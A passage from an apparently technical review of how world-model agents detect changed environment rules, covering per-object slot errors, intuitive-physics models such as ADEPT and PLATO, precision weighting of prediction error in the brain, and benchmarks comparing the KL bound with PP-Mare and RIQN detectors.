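Here xᵢ and x̂ᵢ are the actual and predicted values of pixel i, and Mᵢⱼ is the predicted mask, close to 1 where the model expects to see object j and close to 0 elsewhere. With a sharp mask, Eⱼ is the mean squared error over the object's pixels. The last column of the table shows Eⱼ divided by the noise variance, with the same minimum standard deviation of 0.02 as before.

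| Source of error | Slot | Summed squared error | Error per pixel | Error per pixel ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaint | Wallpaper | 30 | 0.01 | 25 |
| Lamp | Lamp | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Lock | Door | 2.56 | 0.64 | 1,600 |

Repaint's summed error is about 12 times Lock's, but its error per pixel is 64 times smaller. A threshold of 0.4 on the error per pixel would flag Lock but not the lamp or Repaint.

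The reversal comes from dividing by area, which leaves only contrast. If the new paint shifted the wallpaper by 0.9 instead of 0.1, the wallpaper's error would be 0.81, above Lock's 0.64. Repainting only the door, with a shift of 0.8, would score the same as locking it. Swap also scores 0.64, although its regret is nearly three times Lock's. Finding the mispredicted object therefore doesn't show that the error matters, and the monitor still needs a measure of each object's relevance.

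Slots make relevance easier to assign because an engineer can label five objects by hand, which isn't practical for 4,096 pixels. The labels could still be wrong. Anyone labelling the corridor before Sign rule would have marked the sign as irrelevant.

The value function could also supply the weights for the slot errors. SOLD's critic takes slots as input, so an engineer could replace a single predicted slot with the observed one and recompute the value. Under Lock, replacing the door's slot would lower the value from 0.656 to 0.590. Under Repaint, replacing the wallpaper's slot would leave the value unchanged, as long as the critic ignores the new shade. This method has the same weakness as other value-weighted errors, because the critic learned its values before the change.

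### Do objects help to detect impossible events?

Researchers have mostly tested object-based prediction error on the violation-of-expectation task, where V-JEPA did well on simple videos and poorly on harder ones. *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) introduced a model for this task called ADEPT. A network trained on labelled objects represents each object in a video as a rough box or ellipsoid with a position, velocity and size. ADEPT then keeps many guesses about the scene, simulates each with a physics engine, and gives more weight to those that fit the next frame. Its surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what it observed, and a video's score is the highest surprise at any moment.

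An ordinary physics engine gives impossible events almost no probability, so after one occurs, none of the model's guesses would fit the scene. Smith and colleagues therefore let simulated objects occasionally appear, vanish or change speed at random, which allows the model to continue after a violation.

Smith and colleagues tested ADEPT on 1,512 videos in eight scenarios, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. ADEPT gave the impossible video the higher score in 79% of pairs, compared with 47% to 63% for three networks without object representations. On a smaller set that 60 people also rated, ADEPT performed close to human level in six scenarios. On IntPhys videos of vanishing objects, which have richer textures, it reached 73% after the researchers retrained its vision network, and the best of the other networks reached 65%.

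Unlike ADEPT, whose physics is built in, PLATO learned its physics from 300,000 videos (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022, *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*). PLATO predicts a code of 16 numbers for each object from the object's history and its interactions with the others. The comparison model had a single code of 128 numbers for the whole scene, the same total as PLATO's codes for eight objects.

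| Principle tested | PLATO | Single code |
|---|---|---|
| Objects move along continuous paths | 89% | 71% |
| Moving objects don't change direction without cause | 73% | 69% |
| Solid objects don't pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Hidden objects still exist | 68% | 51% |
| Objects keep their properties, such as shape | 66% | 49% |

Chance performance is 50%, and the single-code model's two best results varied widely between training runs. PLATO also passed 77% to 97% of tests on three of ADEPT's scenarios without retraining. But the simulator supplied the true outline of every object and tracked the objects from frame to frame, and a robot would have to do both itself.

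ADEPT and PLATO both score the whole scene. For PLATO, Piloto and colleagues sum the squared error over every pixel and frame, and their figures imply that the total was only about 1% to 9% higher for impossible videos than for possible ones. PLATO's advantage therefore came from better predictions, and the experiment doesn't test whether measuring error object by object helps.

Traub and colleagues did test that, with a model called Loci-Looped. It learns to separate objects without labels, although it receives an image of the empty background. For each object, it blends what it sees with what it predicted:

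state = α × observed state + (1 − α) × predicted state

The model learns to set α separately for each object. When an object passes behind a screen, α falls to nearly 0, and the model tracks the object using only its own predictions. In videos where objects were hidden for a quarter of their time in the scene, 96.6% of Loci-Looped's slots finished close to the right object, compared with 3.2% of SAVi's.

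Traub and colleagues then used videos in which two objects went behind a screen and only one came out. The slot error was higher than in normal videos when the missing object should have reappeared (p = 0.047), and clearly higher when the screen fell and revealed nothing behind it (p < 0.001). This is the most direct evidence for per-object error, but it rests on 11 videos of one kind of violation. The researchers also excluded from the analysis slots that had lost track of their object, which a deployed monitor couldn't identify.

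Taking the mask from the prediction probably helps in this case, because the monitor checks the place where the object should be. In one IntPhys example from Xu and Cai, three video models without slots had higher error at the site of the violation in the possible video than in the impossible one. They suggest this happened because the possible video contained a moving object there, which is harder to predict than an empty background.

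### Agents that plan with slots

Mosbach and colleagues compared SOLD with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on tasks in which a simulated robot arm reaches for, pushes or picks up an object. In half of the tasks the target was red, or the reddest object. In the other half it was the object whose colour differed from all the others, so the agent had to compare them. The table gives average success rates.

| Target | SOLD | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD with an ordinary encoder |
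|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red or reddest object | 89% | 82% | 84% | 55% |
| Odd one out | 75% | 33% | 17% | 7% |

The last column is the fairest test of slots because the rest of the agent stays the same. However, DreamerV3 beat SOLD at pushing and picking up the red block (97% on each, against 83% and 86%). The researchers also designed these tasks themselves to require reasoning about objects.

Dividing the scene into objects doesn't ensure that a model learns how they affect one another. Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, replaced DINO-WM's 196 image patches with a few object slots and left its predictor unchanged. Success at pushing a block to a target fell from 91% to 61%. Training a JEPA-style predictor on the slots raised it to 76%.

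Hiding one object's recent history during training made the model infer that object's state from the other objects and the agent's actions. This raised success to 89%. The model's input was about 1% the size of DINO-WM's, and it planned more than eight times as fast.

A monitor also needs a model that has learned these interactions. Suppose a corridor model predicts the door only from the door's own past. The door has always been shut just before a push, so the model predicts that it will stay shut. Each normal push then gives the door's slot an error of 0.64. If the door is locked, it stays shut as predicted, and the error disappears.

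### Detecting a changed rule

No published study seems to use per-slot error to find a changed rule. *Modeling What Changes* (Gote, 2026) comes close, with a model that predicts which of three to eight objects on a table will change and copies the rest unchanged. Its predictions of which objects would change had F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.87, where F1 combines missed and false detections and 1 is perfect. But its predictions of how far the objects would move were about as bad as assuming they wouldn't move at all. The changes were also ordinary results of pushing, and the rules stayed the same.

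*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) describes a way to detect changes in an environment's rules by modeling them as explicit rules instead of using slots. Each rule has conditions and a predicted effect, such as "if the agent pushes the door, it opens". The agent raises an alarm when the same rule fails twice in a row, or when predictions from the same state keep failing.

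In the corridor, Lock would trigger this alarm on the second push. Under Sign rule, pushes fail half the time, so the alarm would go off after six trips on average. A door that had always stuck on 10% of pushes would cause a false alarm about once every 110 pushes. The detector also doesn't measure relevance, so if it had a rule that the wallpaper stays the same colour, the alarm would go off after Repaint.

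A failed rule can also help explain the change. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes splitting the failed rule along one feature of the state and adding a new rule for the unexpected outcome. If the agent's features include the sign, the split could separate pushes made while the sign is lit from pushes made while it is dark.

### When slots go wrong

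A small object may not get a slot of its own. Leaving the corridor's door out of the reconstruction adds at most 2.56 to the reconstruction error, so a model with too few slots might put the door and the wallpaper in the same slot. Lock's error, averaged over 3,004 pixels, would then be 0.0009, and Repaint's would again be higher, at 0.01.

Large objects have the opposite problem. Their larger prediction errors attract several slots at once, Traub and colleagues explain, so Loci-Looped makes only one empty slot available at a time and waits two steps before adding another. Splitting the wallpaper across several slots wouldn't change its error per pixel, but a relevance label attached to one slot would no longer cover the whole object.

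Slots can also swap objects. If the door and the lamp trade slots between the prediction and the observation, a monitor that compares slots by number reports two errors even though neither object changed. It can instead match each predicted slot to the most similar observed one, but this fails if an object changes enough to resemble another.

Textured scenes make all of these problems more likely. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* that slot attention is too sensitive to low-level features, which limits how well it picks out contours and shapes. Patterned wallpaper might therefore be split by colour into several slots. One remedy is to reconstruct the features of a pretrained image network instead of pixels, as *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes. Nam and colleagues also use an encoder built on pretrained features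 in their main experiments, but they still name its quality as a limit on performance.

A change in the relation between two objects is harder to locate, because the error appears in whichever object behaves unexpectedly. Under Sign rule, the error appears only in the door's slot, not the sign's. Slots would still shorten the search for the cause, because there would be five on-or-off features to check instead of 1,000. Ten pushes would then be enough to make a chance match unlikely, compared with 18 before. The sign would need its own slot, though, which it might not get because it is as small as the door.

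A model can also miss a broken relation because the object's position is only slightly wrong. In one of ADEPT's tests, an object ends up on the far side of a solid wall. ADEPT detected the object in the right place but kept its estimate on the near side, because its distance measure ignored the wall and the two positions were close enough for the difference to pass as measurement error.

Domberg and Schildbach found that global changes often cause small errors across many variables, while local changes cause concentrated ones. Suppose gravity increases and each of ten object slots has an error 1.5 standard deviations above normal. No slot crosses an alarm limit of three standard deviations, but if the errors are independent, their sum is 1.5 × √10 = 4.7 standard deviations above normal. The sum dilutes the error from a local change, such as a single locked door, so a monitor should check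 both the largest slot error and the sum.

A high total error across slots doesn't identify gravity as the cause, since a camera fault could also produce small errors in every slot. The direction of the errors is more informative. If every unsupported object falls faster than the model predicted, a change in gravity is much more likely than ten separate faults.

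## Precision weighting of prediction error in the brain

Measuring error object by object doesn't determine how much each error should count. According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain predicts its sensory input, and the senses pass on only the errors. The brain then scales each error by its precision, the inverse of its variance, so that reliable signals change its beliefs more than noisy ones. The noise-normalised error described earlier divides a machine's error by its variance for a similar reason.

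Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole (2017), in *Attention in the predictive mind*, compare the scheme to running a network of informants. An analyst can ask informants for everything they know, or can give them the current best guess and ask only for corrections. Corrections take fewer messages when the guesses are mostly right. The brain would stack many such exchanges in a hierarchy, with higher levels predicting slow, abstract matters and lower levels predicting brief, concrete ones. In the analogy, a higher level might predict whether a business is growing, and a lower level how many vans will leave tonight.

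### How precision scales an update

Suppose the brain holds a prior estimate m with precision π_p, and then receives an observation x with precision π_s. If both have normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives

new estimate = m + [π_s / (π_p + π_s)] × (x − m)

The fraction is the weight on the prediction error. With a prior estimate of 0, a prior precision of 1 and an observation of 10, the error is 10 whatever the sensory precision, but the estimate moves further when the sensory precision is higher.

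| Sensory precision | Weight on the error | New estimate | Precision of the new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.25 |

Ransom and colleagues suggest that this weighting partly explains ventriloquism. If hearing places the voice at 0 degrees with a precision of 1, and vision places the puppet's moving mouth at 10 degrees with a precision of 4, the combined estimate is 8 degrees, close to the puppet.

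The weight on a prediction error depends only on the ratio of sensory precision to prior precision, so a less certain prior raises the weight just as a clearer signal does. *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference* separates sensory noise from volatility, which is uncertainty about how the environment itself changes. Noise lowers the weight, and volatility raises it. Suppose the prior estimate is 0 with a variance of 1, and an observation of 10 has a precision of 0.25. The weight is 0.2, and the estimate moves to 2. If the quantity can also drift between observations, adding 3 to the prior variance, the prior precision drops from 1 to 0.25. The weight then rises to 0.5, and the estimate moves to 5.

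The update rule doesn't detect unforeseen changes in the environment, because it assumes that none have occurred and that the precisions are correct. With a sensory precision of 4, the difference between observation and prediction should have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so an error of 10 is about nine standard deviations. A change detector would flag an error that large, but the update rule just moves the estimate to 8.

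### Expected and unexpected uncertainty

Neuroscientists distinguish two kinds of uncertainty behind a failed prediction. Expected uncertainty is unreliability that the brain has learned to expect, as with a door that sticks on one push in ten. Unexpected uncertainty arises when the failure suggests that the rule behind the prediction has changed. Expected uncertainty should reduce the weight on an error and unexpected uncertainty should increase it, but a single failure can look the same in both cases.

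*Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs* describes a task that makes the difference measurable. On each trial, participants see a shape and hear a tone, each of which predicts whether they will win or lose money. Only one of the two cues is valid at any time, and it is right on 90% of trials. The valid cue switches five or six times in 60 trials.

Suppose a participant is certain that the shape is the valid cue. The shape predicts a win, the tone predicts a loss, and the participant loses. With six switches in 60 trials, the chance of a switch is about one in ten per trial. The loss could come from a switch, with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, or from an ordinary failure of the shape, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the two explanations are equally likely. If the cues conflict on the next trial and the tone is right again, the odds become nine to one that the tone is now valid.

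If both cues had predicted a win, the loss would have been more surprising but would have carried no information about a switch, because it is equally unlikely whichever cue is valid.

| Cues before the loss | Surprise, −ln p | Change in belief, as a KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Shape predicts a win, tone a loss | 1.7 nats | 0.51 nats |
| Both predict a win | 2.3 nats | 0 |

*Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* notes that some researchers call the KL divergence "Bayesian surprise" and others call it "model updating". Latent surprise is also a KL divergence, but it measures a change in belief about the current state rather than about the rules. When the encoder is certain of the current state, latent surprise equals −ln p. It then behaves like the first column of the table, and a harmless one-off event can raise it as much as a lasting change.

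### Surprise without a change of belief

O'Reilly, Schüffelgen and colleagues (2013), in *Dissociable effects of surprise and model update in parietal and anterior cingulate cortex*, designed an experiment to separate surprise from updating. Seventeen people moved their eyes as quickly as possible to a dot that appeared somewhere on a circle. The dots clustered in one region for 10 to 20 trials, then jumped to another, and a new colour marked each jump. A quarter of the dots were grey and could appear anywhere. The participants knew that a grey dot's position didn't help predict later ones.

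Both kinds of unexpected dot slowed the participants' eye movements. After a grey dot, though, they reached the next dot in 408 ms on average, compared with 402 ms on ordinary trials. The difference was not significant, which suggests they had kept their old expectations. They looked longer at the first dot of a new colour than at a grey one.

The researchers ran a Bayesian learning model on the same dots to calculate how surprising each one was and how much it should change the predictions. They compared these values with brain activity measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Activity in the posterior parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, rose with surprise. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain's midline, rose with the size of the change in predictions and showed no effect of surprise.

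The participants' pupils also widened with surprise and then, slightly later, narrowed with updating. A second experiment with 18 people found the same pattern. The narrowing was unexpected. Pupil size may track the release of noradrenaline, a chemical messenger that some theories treat as a signal of uncertainty or as a "reset" for the brain's model, and both theories suggest that pupils should widen after a change. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that the first dot in a new place also showed participants where to look next, so it reduced their uncertainty. They caution that arousal and attention affect pupils too.

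Participants could tell from the colour whether to update their model, whereas an agent at a locked door has to work this out for itself. The experiment is good evidence that the brain can respond to an error without changing its model, but it doesn't show how the brain decides which errors should change the model.

Later studies only partly agree on where these signals arise. *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* notes that two studies found updating signals in the dorsal anterior cingulate, while a third found surprise signals there and no region that responded purely to updating. *Information Theoretic Characterization of Uncertainty Distinguishes Surprise From Accuracy Signals* found surprise signals in the posterior cingulate, the anterior insula and the striatum, where O'Reilly and colleagues had not found them. A recent fMRI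 study of children, *Neural and behavioural differences in multisensory statistical and reinforcement learning*, found that surprise affected brain activity when the children judged matches but not when they chose between options.

Timing may distinguish surprise from belief updating better than location does. In *Neural surprise in somatosensory Bayesian learning*, electrical recordings showed a response to surprise from about 70 ms after a touch and a weaker response to belief updating at 140 to 180 ms. That order makes sense because the brain can compute this form of surprise before revising its beliefs, but it can't measure an update until the update has begun.

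### Separate errors for states and rewards

The brain also appears to compute errors about what happens next separately from errors about reward. In *States versus Rewards* (Gläscher, Daw and colleagues, 2010), volunteers made two left-or-right choices in a row, moving through a tree of abstract images to one of three outcomes. Each choice led to one of two images with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. For the first 80 trials, a prompt dictated every choice and the outcomes paid nothing. The volunteers then learned that the outcomes were worth 0, 10 and 25 cents, and chose freely for another 80 trials.

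A learner driven only by reward would have learned nothing in the first session. But 13 of the 18 people in the analysis made the better choice on their very first free trial, which would happen by chance about one time in 20. Gläscher and colleagues modelled this learning with a state prediction error, which is 1 minus the probability that the person had given to the image that appeared:

error = 1 − T(s, a, s′)

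T(s, a, s′) ← T(s, a, s′) + 0.21 × error

Here T is the estimated probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and 0.21 is the learning rate that best fitted the choices. If someone gives an image a probability of 0.3 and it appears, the error is 0.7 and the estimate rises to 0.45. Shuffling the first session's trials made the model fit later choices worse in 99.6% of 1,000 attempts, so the volunteers' beliefs depended on the sequence they had experienced.

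Activity in the intraparietal sulcus and lateral prefrontal cortex tracked state prediction error, while activity in the ventral striatum tracked reward prediction error. Across participants, a stronger state-error response in the right intraparietal sulcus during the first session correlated with better early choices in the second (r = 0.57). The state-error signal was present before any outcome had a value, so the brain learned about states that didn't yet matter to the task.

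The state prediction error signal is not weighted by precision. Even after someone had learned the 0.7 and 0.3 probabilities perfectly, their state prediction error would still average 0.42. The signal might also reflect general attention to unexpected events. Gläscher and colleagues tested this by comparing state prediction error with the size of the reward prediction error, whether positive or negative, since an unexpected reward should also attract attention. State prediction error explained activity in the intraparietal sulcus better, but they concede that their design can't rule out attention.

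*Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* later replicated the two error signals in 28 people, although it found the state error in the insula and the prefrontal cortex. But the two signals aren't cleanly separated. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) found in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* that activity in the ventral striatum reflected both predictions from a learned model and predictions learned directly from reward, in about the proportions that best explained people's choices.

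Dopamine neurons also respond to more than value. In rats and humans, they respond when a reward changes to a different one of equal value, according to *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) reports that groups of these neurons also signal what the error was about. A brain that stored only values couldn't revise them when its needs changed, because it wouldn't know which reward to expect. Task-filtered models have the same weakness when they discard the corridor's sign.

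### Errors scaled to reward variability

*Scaling prediction errors to reward variability benefits error-driven learning in humans* (Diederen and Schultz, 2015) tested whether people discount errors from a noisy source. Thirty-one participants predicted a series of rewards between 0 and 100 points, drawn from distributions with a mean of 35 or 65 and a standard deviation of 5, 10 or 15. Before each prediction, a short, medium or tall bar showed how variable the next reward would be.

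Participants' first guesses were about 50, so they were typically wrong by 15. A learner who knew this would have a prior variance of 15² = 225. Under the update rule, it should give the first reward a weight of 225/(225 + 25) = 0.9 when the rewards' standard deviation is 5, but only 0.5 when it is 15. So the weight should be 1.8 times as large in the less variable condition.

Diederen and Schultz fitted a learning model that divides each error by

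1 − ν + ν × ln(standard deviation)

where ν runs from 0 for no scaling to 1 for full scaling. The average participant had a ν of 0.51, and those near 0.5 predicted the means most accurately. With ν = 0.5, an error of 15 points counts as 11.5 when the standard deviation is 5 and as 8.1 when it is 15, a ratio of 1.4. Dividing by the standard deviation itself would give 3 and 1. That shrinks errors from the noisy source so much that the learner hardly moves, which is why the researchers expected partial scaling to work best.

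The group result is fairly convincing, but individuals varied. The scaled model fitted significantly better for only 16 of the 31 participants, and nine didn't learn more cautiously from noisier rewards. Scaling was absent in the practice sessions, so people probably first had to learn how variable the rewards were. Diederen, Spencer and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum*, found a matching pattern in the brain, with activity in the dopamine-producing midbrain and the ventral striatum rising more steeply with prediction error when rewards varied less.

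Haarsma, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) report in *Precision weighting of cortical unsigned prediction error signals benefits learning* that the cortex weights the size of an error by its precision, that dopamine mediates the weighting, and that psychosis impairs it. They later corrected a graph of positive symptoms, such as hallucinations and delusions, because its scores didn't follow the calculation in the text. Faulty weighting could be harmful because, under the update rule, a person who gives a signal with a precision of 0.25 the weight due to a precision of 4 would move their estimate to 8 when the evidence justifies only 2.

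### Does attention reduce to precision?

Feldman and Friston (2010), in *Attention, Uncertainty, and Free-Energy*, propose that attention is the brain's estimation of precision. They simulated the Posner task, in which a cue indicates where a target will probably appear and people respond faster when the cue is correct. In their model, precision depends on the state of the world, so a cue can raise the expected precision of signals from one side, which gives errors there more influence. The simulated responses reproduced several known features of attention, including its capture by sudden events and the trade-off between speed and accuracy. The simulation shows that precision weighting could produce these effects, but it doesn't establish that the brain produces them this way.

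Ransom and colleagues accept much of this account. A loud bang may attract attention because strong signals tend to be less noisy, and a pointing finger because people have learned that it usually indicates something they can see clearly. But they argue that the account fails when people choose what to attend to. Their main example is a 1975 experiment by Neisser and Becklen, who used half-silvered mirrors to show two films in the same place at once, one of a hand-clapping game and one of a ball game. Viewers could easily follow either film and switch between them at will. The films were equally clear, so correct estimates of their precision would not favour either one.

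Like the two films, the corridor's door and wallpaper have the same precision, so noise-normalised error ranks Repaint above Lock. To reverse that order, a monitor would have to give each wallpaper pixel less than a twelfth of the weight of a door pixel, which precision does not justify.

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, whose version of the theory Ransom and colleagues criticise, replies that attending is a kind of action. It amplifies a signal, making it more precise relative to background noise, so expecting high precision can produce it. Ransom and colleagues answer that this holds equally for both films, so it explains why the film someone attends to becomes clearer but not why they chose that film. They say this reading reduces the theory to the truism that attention enhances whatever we attend to.

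They also consider the reply that goals are beliefs about one's own behaviour. A person who believes "I will seek shelter when it rains" reduces prediction error by seeking shelter, so the theory would need no separate notion of reward. But the belief needed to explain a switch between films is something like "I will attend to what I want", which already includes the preference it is meant to explain.

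Another reply divides attention into precision and salience. *A World Unto Itself* takes the active inference view that brains perceive and act to reduce uncertainty. It treats precision as a property of the sensory data and salience as a property of how an agent samples the world, such as where it looks to learn the most. Iennaco (2026) draws the same division in a conference poster on whether predictive models explain attention. Goals enter separately. *The fetus/infant* describes them as pragmatic value, which measures how far a plan brings about the states the agent prefers.

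This is the most plausible reply, but it concedes the main point, because it derives task relevance from preferences instead of precision. *What is to be Done?* argues that predictive accounts still need reward, and that the brain also learns the values of events and actions through prediction errors. Reward and prediction error can therefore belong to one theory without being the same quantity.

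Using low precision to mark something as irrelevant can also make the agent's beliefs about it inaccurate. If the corridor agent treated its clear view of the sign as noisy, with a precision of 0.25 instead of 4, it would mostly keep its prior belief about the sign whatever it saw. That would do no harm during training, but under Sign rule the agent would often push a locked door because it was wrong about the sign. A separate weight for relevance would leave its belief about the sign accurate.

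### Can precision explain any result?

The update rule has enough freedom to fit almost anything if nobody measures the precisions independently. With a prior of 0 and an observation of 10, a final estimate μ between 0 and 10 implies a ratio of sensory to prior precision of

μ / (10 − μ)

An estimate of 8 implies a ratio of 4, an estimate of 2 implies 0.25, and an estimate of 5 implies 1. Only an estimate outside the range from 0 to 10 would contradict the rule. A researcher who infers precision from the behaviour it is supposed to explain has therefore tested very little. The theory leaves even more room to fit the data, because the brain must infer precision too. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* notes that precisions vary with context and between senses, and that the system can therefore control them.

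This criticism doesn't apply equally to every experiment. Diederen and Schultz controlled how variable the rewards were, so their hypothesis could have failed if participants had learned at the same rate from every distribution, as about a third of them did. Their model still has a free scaling parameter for each person, which weakens the test, but the prediction that noisier rewards produce smaller updates doesn't depend on the parameter's exact value.

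Voluntary attention is harder to test in this way, because choosing to attend may change the signal's precision. A fair test would measure how much people's responses to each film varied before they chose one, then predict their choice from those measurements. If the films were equally precise, as Ransom and colleagues argue, the prediction would be no better than chance.

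## Tests that compare detection signals in deep agents

Studies of the brain can't settle which error an artificial agent should monitor. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that run several detectors on the same trained agent, alter its simulated environment and record which detectors respond. These experiments mostly measure whether a detector responds to a change, and only rarely whether the change reduces the agent's reward.

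### The KL bound

The KL bound that Zollicoffer and colleagues introduce in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* is the detector mentioned earlier that needs no hand-set threshold. It compares the model's usual inference of the latent state from its history h and the image x, q(z | h, x), with three that use less information: p(z | h) from the history alone, q(z | h₀, x) from the image alone, and p(z | h₀) from neither, where h₀ is a blank history. The detector raises an alarm unless

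KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ q(z | h₀, x)]

The left side is latent surprise, and the right side is a limit that the model recalculates at every step. Rearranging the terms makes the idea clearer:

KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≥ KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ q(z | h₀, x)]

The left side now measures how much the history improves the model's prediction. The right side measures how much worse the model's reading of the image is without the history. In a familiar environment, the history should help a lot. After a change, it can make the prediction worse than it would be with no history.

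In the corridor, suppose that with a blank history the model assigns equal probability to the door being open or shut, and to the lamp and sign each being on or off. Suppose also that the image alone shows the state of all three. The table gives each one's contribution in nats.

| Part of the latent state | Latent surprise | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp, every step | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Sign, after the first step | 0 | 0.7 |
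| Door, when it opens as usual | 0 | 0.7 |
| Door, after Lock | 7.3 | 0.7 |

On a normal push, the total surprise is 0.7, below the limit of 2.1, so there is no alarm. After Lock, the surprise is 8.0, which exceeds the limit and triggers the alarm. The lamp's irreducible noise adds equally to the surprise and the limit, so it can't trigger the alarm. If the threshold were fixed, an engineer would have to set it above that noise.

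Repainting could also avoid triggering the alarm. If the encoder gives the new wallpaper a code it has never used, latent surprise rises by 7.3 nats, but a blank history predicts that code just as badly, so the limit also rises by 7.3. This requires the encoder to assign the image the same code with and without the model's history. For an unfamiliar image the two codes may well differ, in which case the limit stays at 2.1 and the alarm goes off.

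Zollicoffer and colleagues' theoretical guarantee assumes that training has reduced latent surprise to zero and that the model can represent the true dynamics. They describe the bound as a useful approximation, because KL divergence isn't a true distance and the inequality can fail when nothing has changed. Early in training, the inequality fails on everything. They tested the bound mainly on DreamerV2, and DreamerV3's 1-nat floor would conflict with the zero-surprise assumption.

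### Comparison with a pixel detector and an ensemble

Zollicoffer and colleagues compared the bound with two other detectors. One of them, PP-Mare, is the pixel detector described earlier, which averages the absolute difference between two decoded images. In the corridor, Lock would score 4 × 0.8 / 4,096, or about 0.0008, while a wrong guess about the lamp would score 4 / 4,096, or about 0.0010. A threshold high enough to ignore the lamp would therefore also miss the locked door.

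The recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN) comes from *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021). Each network learns a distribution over the next value of a sensor reading. The detector draws eight samples from each of five models and averages their absolute differences from the actual reading. Although RIQN uses an ensemble, it measures prediction error rather than ensemble disagreement. Random outcomes still raise the score. Half of the samples for the corridor's lamp would be wrong at every step, which would add 2 to the score, while Lock would add 3.2.

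The researchers trained agents in MiniGrid (a set of small grid worlds), four Atari games and four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite. They then altered each environment and ran the old policy without retraining. They tuned PP-Mare and RIQN for each environment.

The bound's false-positive rate was at most 1% in every unaltered environment. PP-Mare's was 3% in MiniGrid, 4% in the Atari game Boxing and about 1% or less elsewhere. RIQN's was 52% in MiniGrid and averaged 31% on Atari and 28% on the control tasks. Even 1% may be too high for a real robot, because if the rate applies to each step, a robot running at 20 steps a second could have a false alarm every five seconds on average.

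The bound usually detected changes in Atari quickly, raising an alarm for seven of the 12 almost as soon as they were observable. It took 53 steps to detect that the player's arm no longer worked in Boxing and 46 to detect slowly increasing gravity in Seaquest. PP-Mare was about twice as fast on both. RIQN was often faster on the control tasks, but the earlier caution about its false alarms applies here.

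Their AUROCs use only latent surprise, without the bound, so only the false-positive rates and delays test it. The table averages the AUROCs for each type of change, counting values reported as "at least 0.99" as 0.99.

| Type of change | Number of changes | Latent surprise | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, Atari | 4 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Rules or contents, Atari | 8 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
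| Rules or layout, MiniGrid | 5 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Body size or mass, control tasks | 8 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Sensor noise, control tasks | 8 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Friction, control tasks | 4 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Joint damping, control tasks | 4 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Of the three signals, latent surprise is the best overall and detects altered appearance most reliably. RIQN is better at detecting sensor noise. One MiniGrid change resembles Lock, with a door that no longer opens even with the right key. On this change, latent surprise scored 0.94, RIQN 0.92 and PP-Mare 0.78.

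The bound also ran about 500 times as fast as RIQN on Atari and 1,300 times as fast on the control tasks, because RIQN has to predict every feature of the observation separately.

### Easy to detect but harmless, hard to detect but costly

In the Atari game Freeway, the player crosses a road full of moving cars. Zollicoffer and colleagues turned all the cars black, made them invisible while they kept moving, or froze them in place. The bound flagged all three changes almost immediately, and latent surprise had an AUROC of 0.985 or higher on each.

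The three changes have very different consequences. Black cars leave the game's rules unchanged, invisible cars can hit a player who can't see them coming, and frozen cars are probably easier to avoid than moving ones. An engineer can't learn which change matters from an alarm that goes off equally fast for all three. The AUROC doesn't help either, because a value near 1 shows only that the score rose after the change.

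The researchers also adapted the bound to IRIS, which compresses frames into discrete codes. The adapted bound detected black cars best, with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for invisible cars and 0.68 for frozen ones. The diffusion model DIAMOND has no latent state to compare, so they used PP-Mare instead. PP-Mare flagged all three kinds of car immediately, with an AUROC of about 0.98 for each.

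Other games show the same mismatch. Latent surprise scored at least 0.99 on two changes that probably make the game easier, removing the monkeys from Kangaroo and giving the player unlimited oxygen in Seaquest. It scored only 0.71 on the disabled arm in Boxing. Its lowest score in MiniGrid was 0.73, for lava placed around the goal.

Increasing the joint damping on Quadruped, a four-legged robot, had the opposite result. All three detectors were near chance, with AUROCs from 0.415 to 0.512, and the bound took about 90 to 113 steps to raise an alarm. The low scores were correct if the robot still ran as well as before, but every detector missed a consequential change if it ran much worse. Zollicoffer and colleagues measured false alarms, delay, AUROC and speed, but not the change in return, so it is unclear which happened.

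### Alarms caused by too little experience

In another MiniGrid test, the researchers disabled the goal and counted a transition as novel only if it involved the fake goal. The bound's accuracy was 0.49, PP-Mare's 0.46 and RIQN's 0.21.

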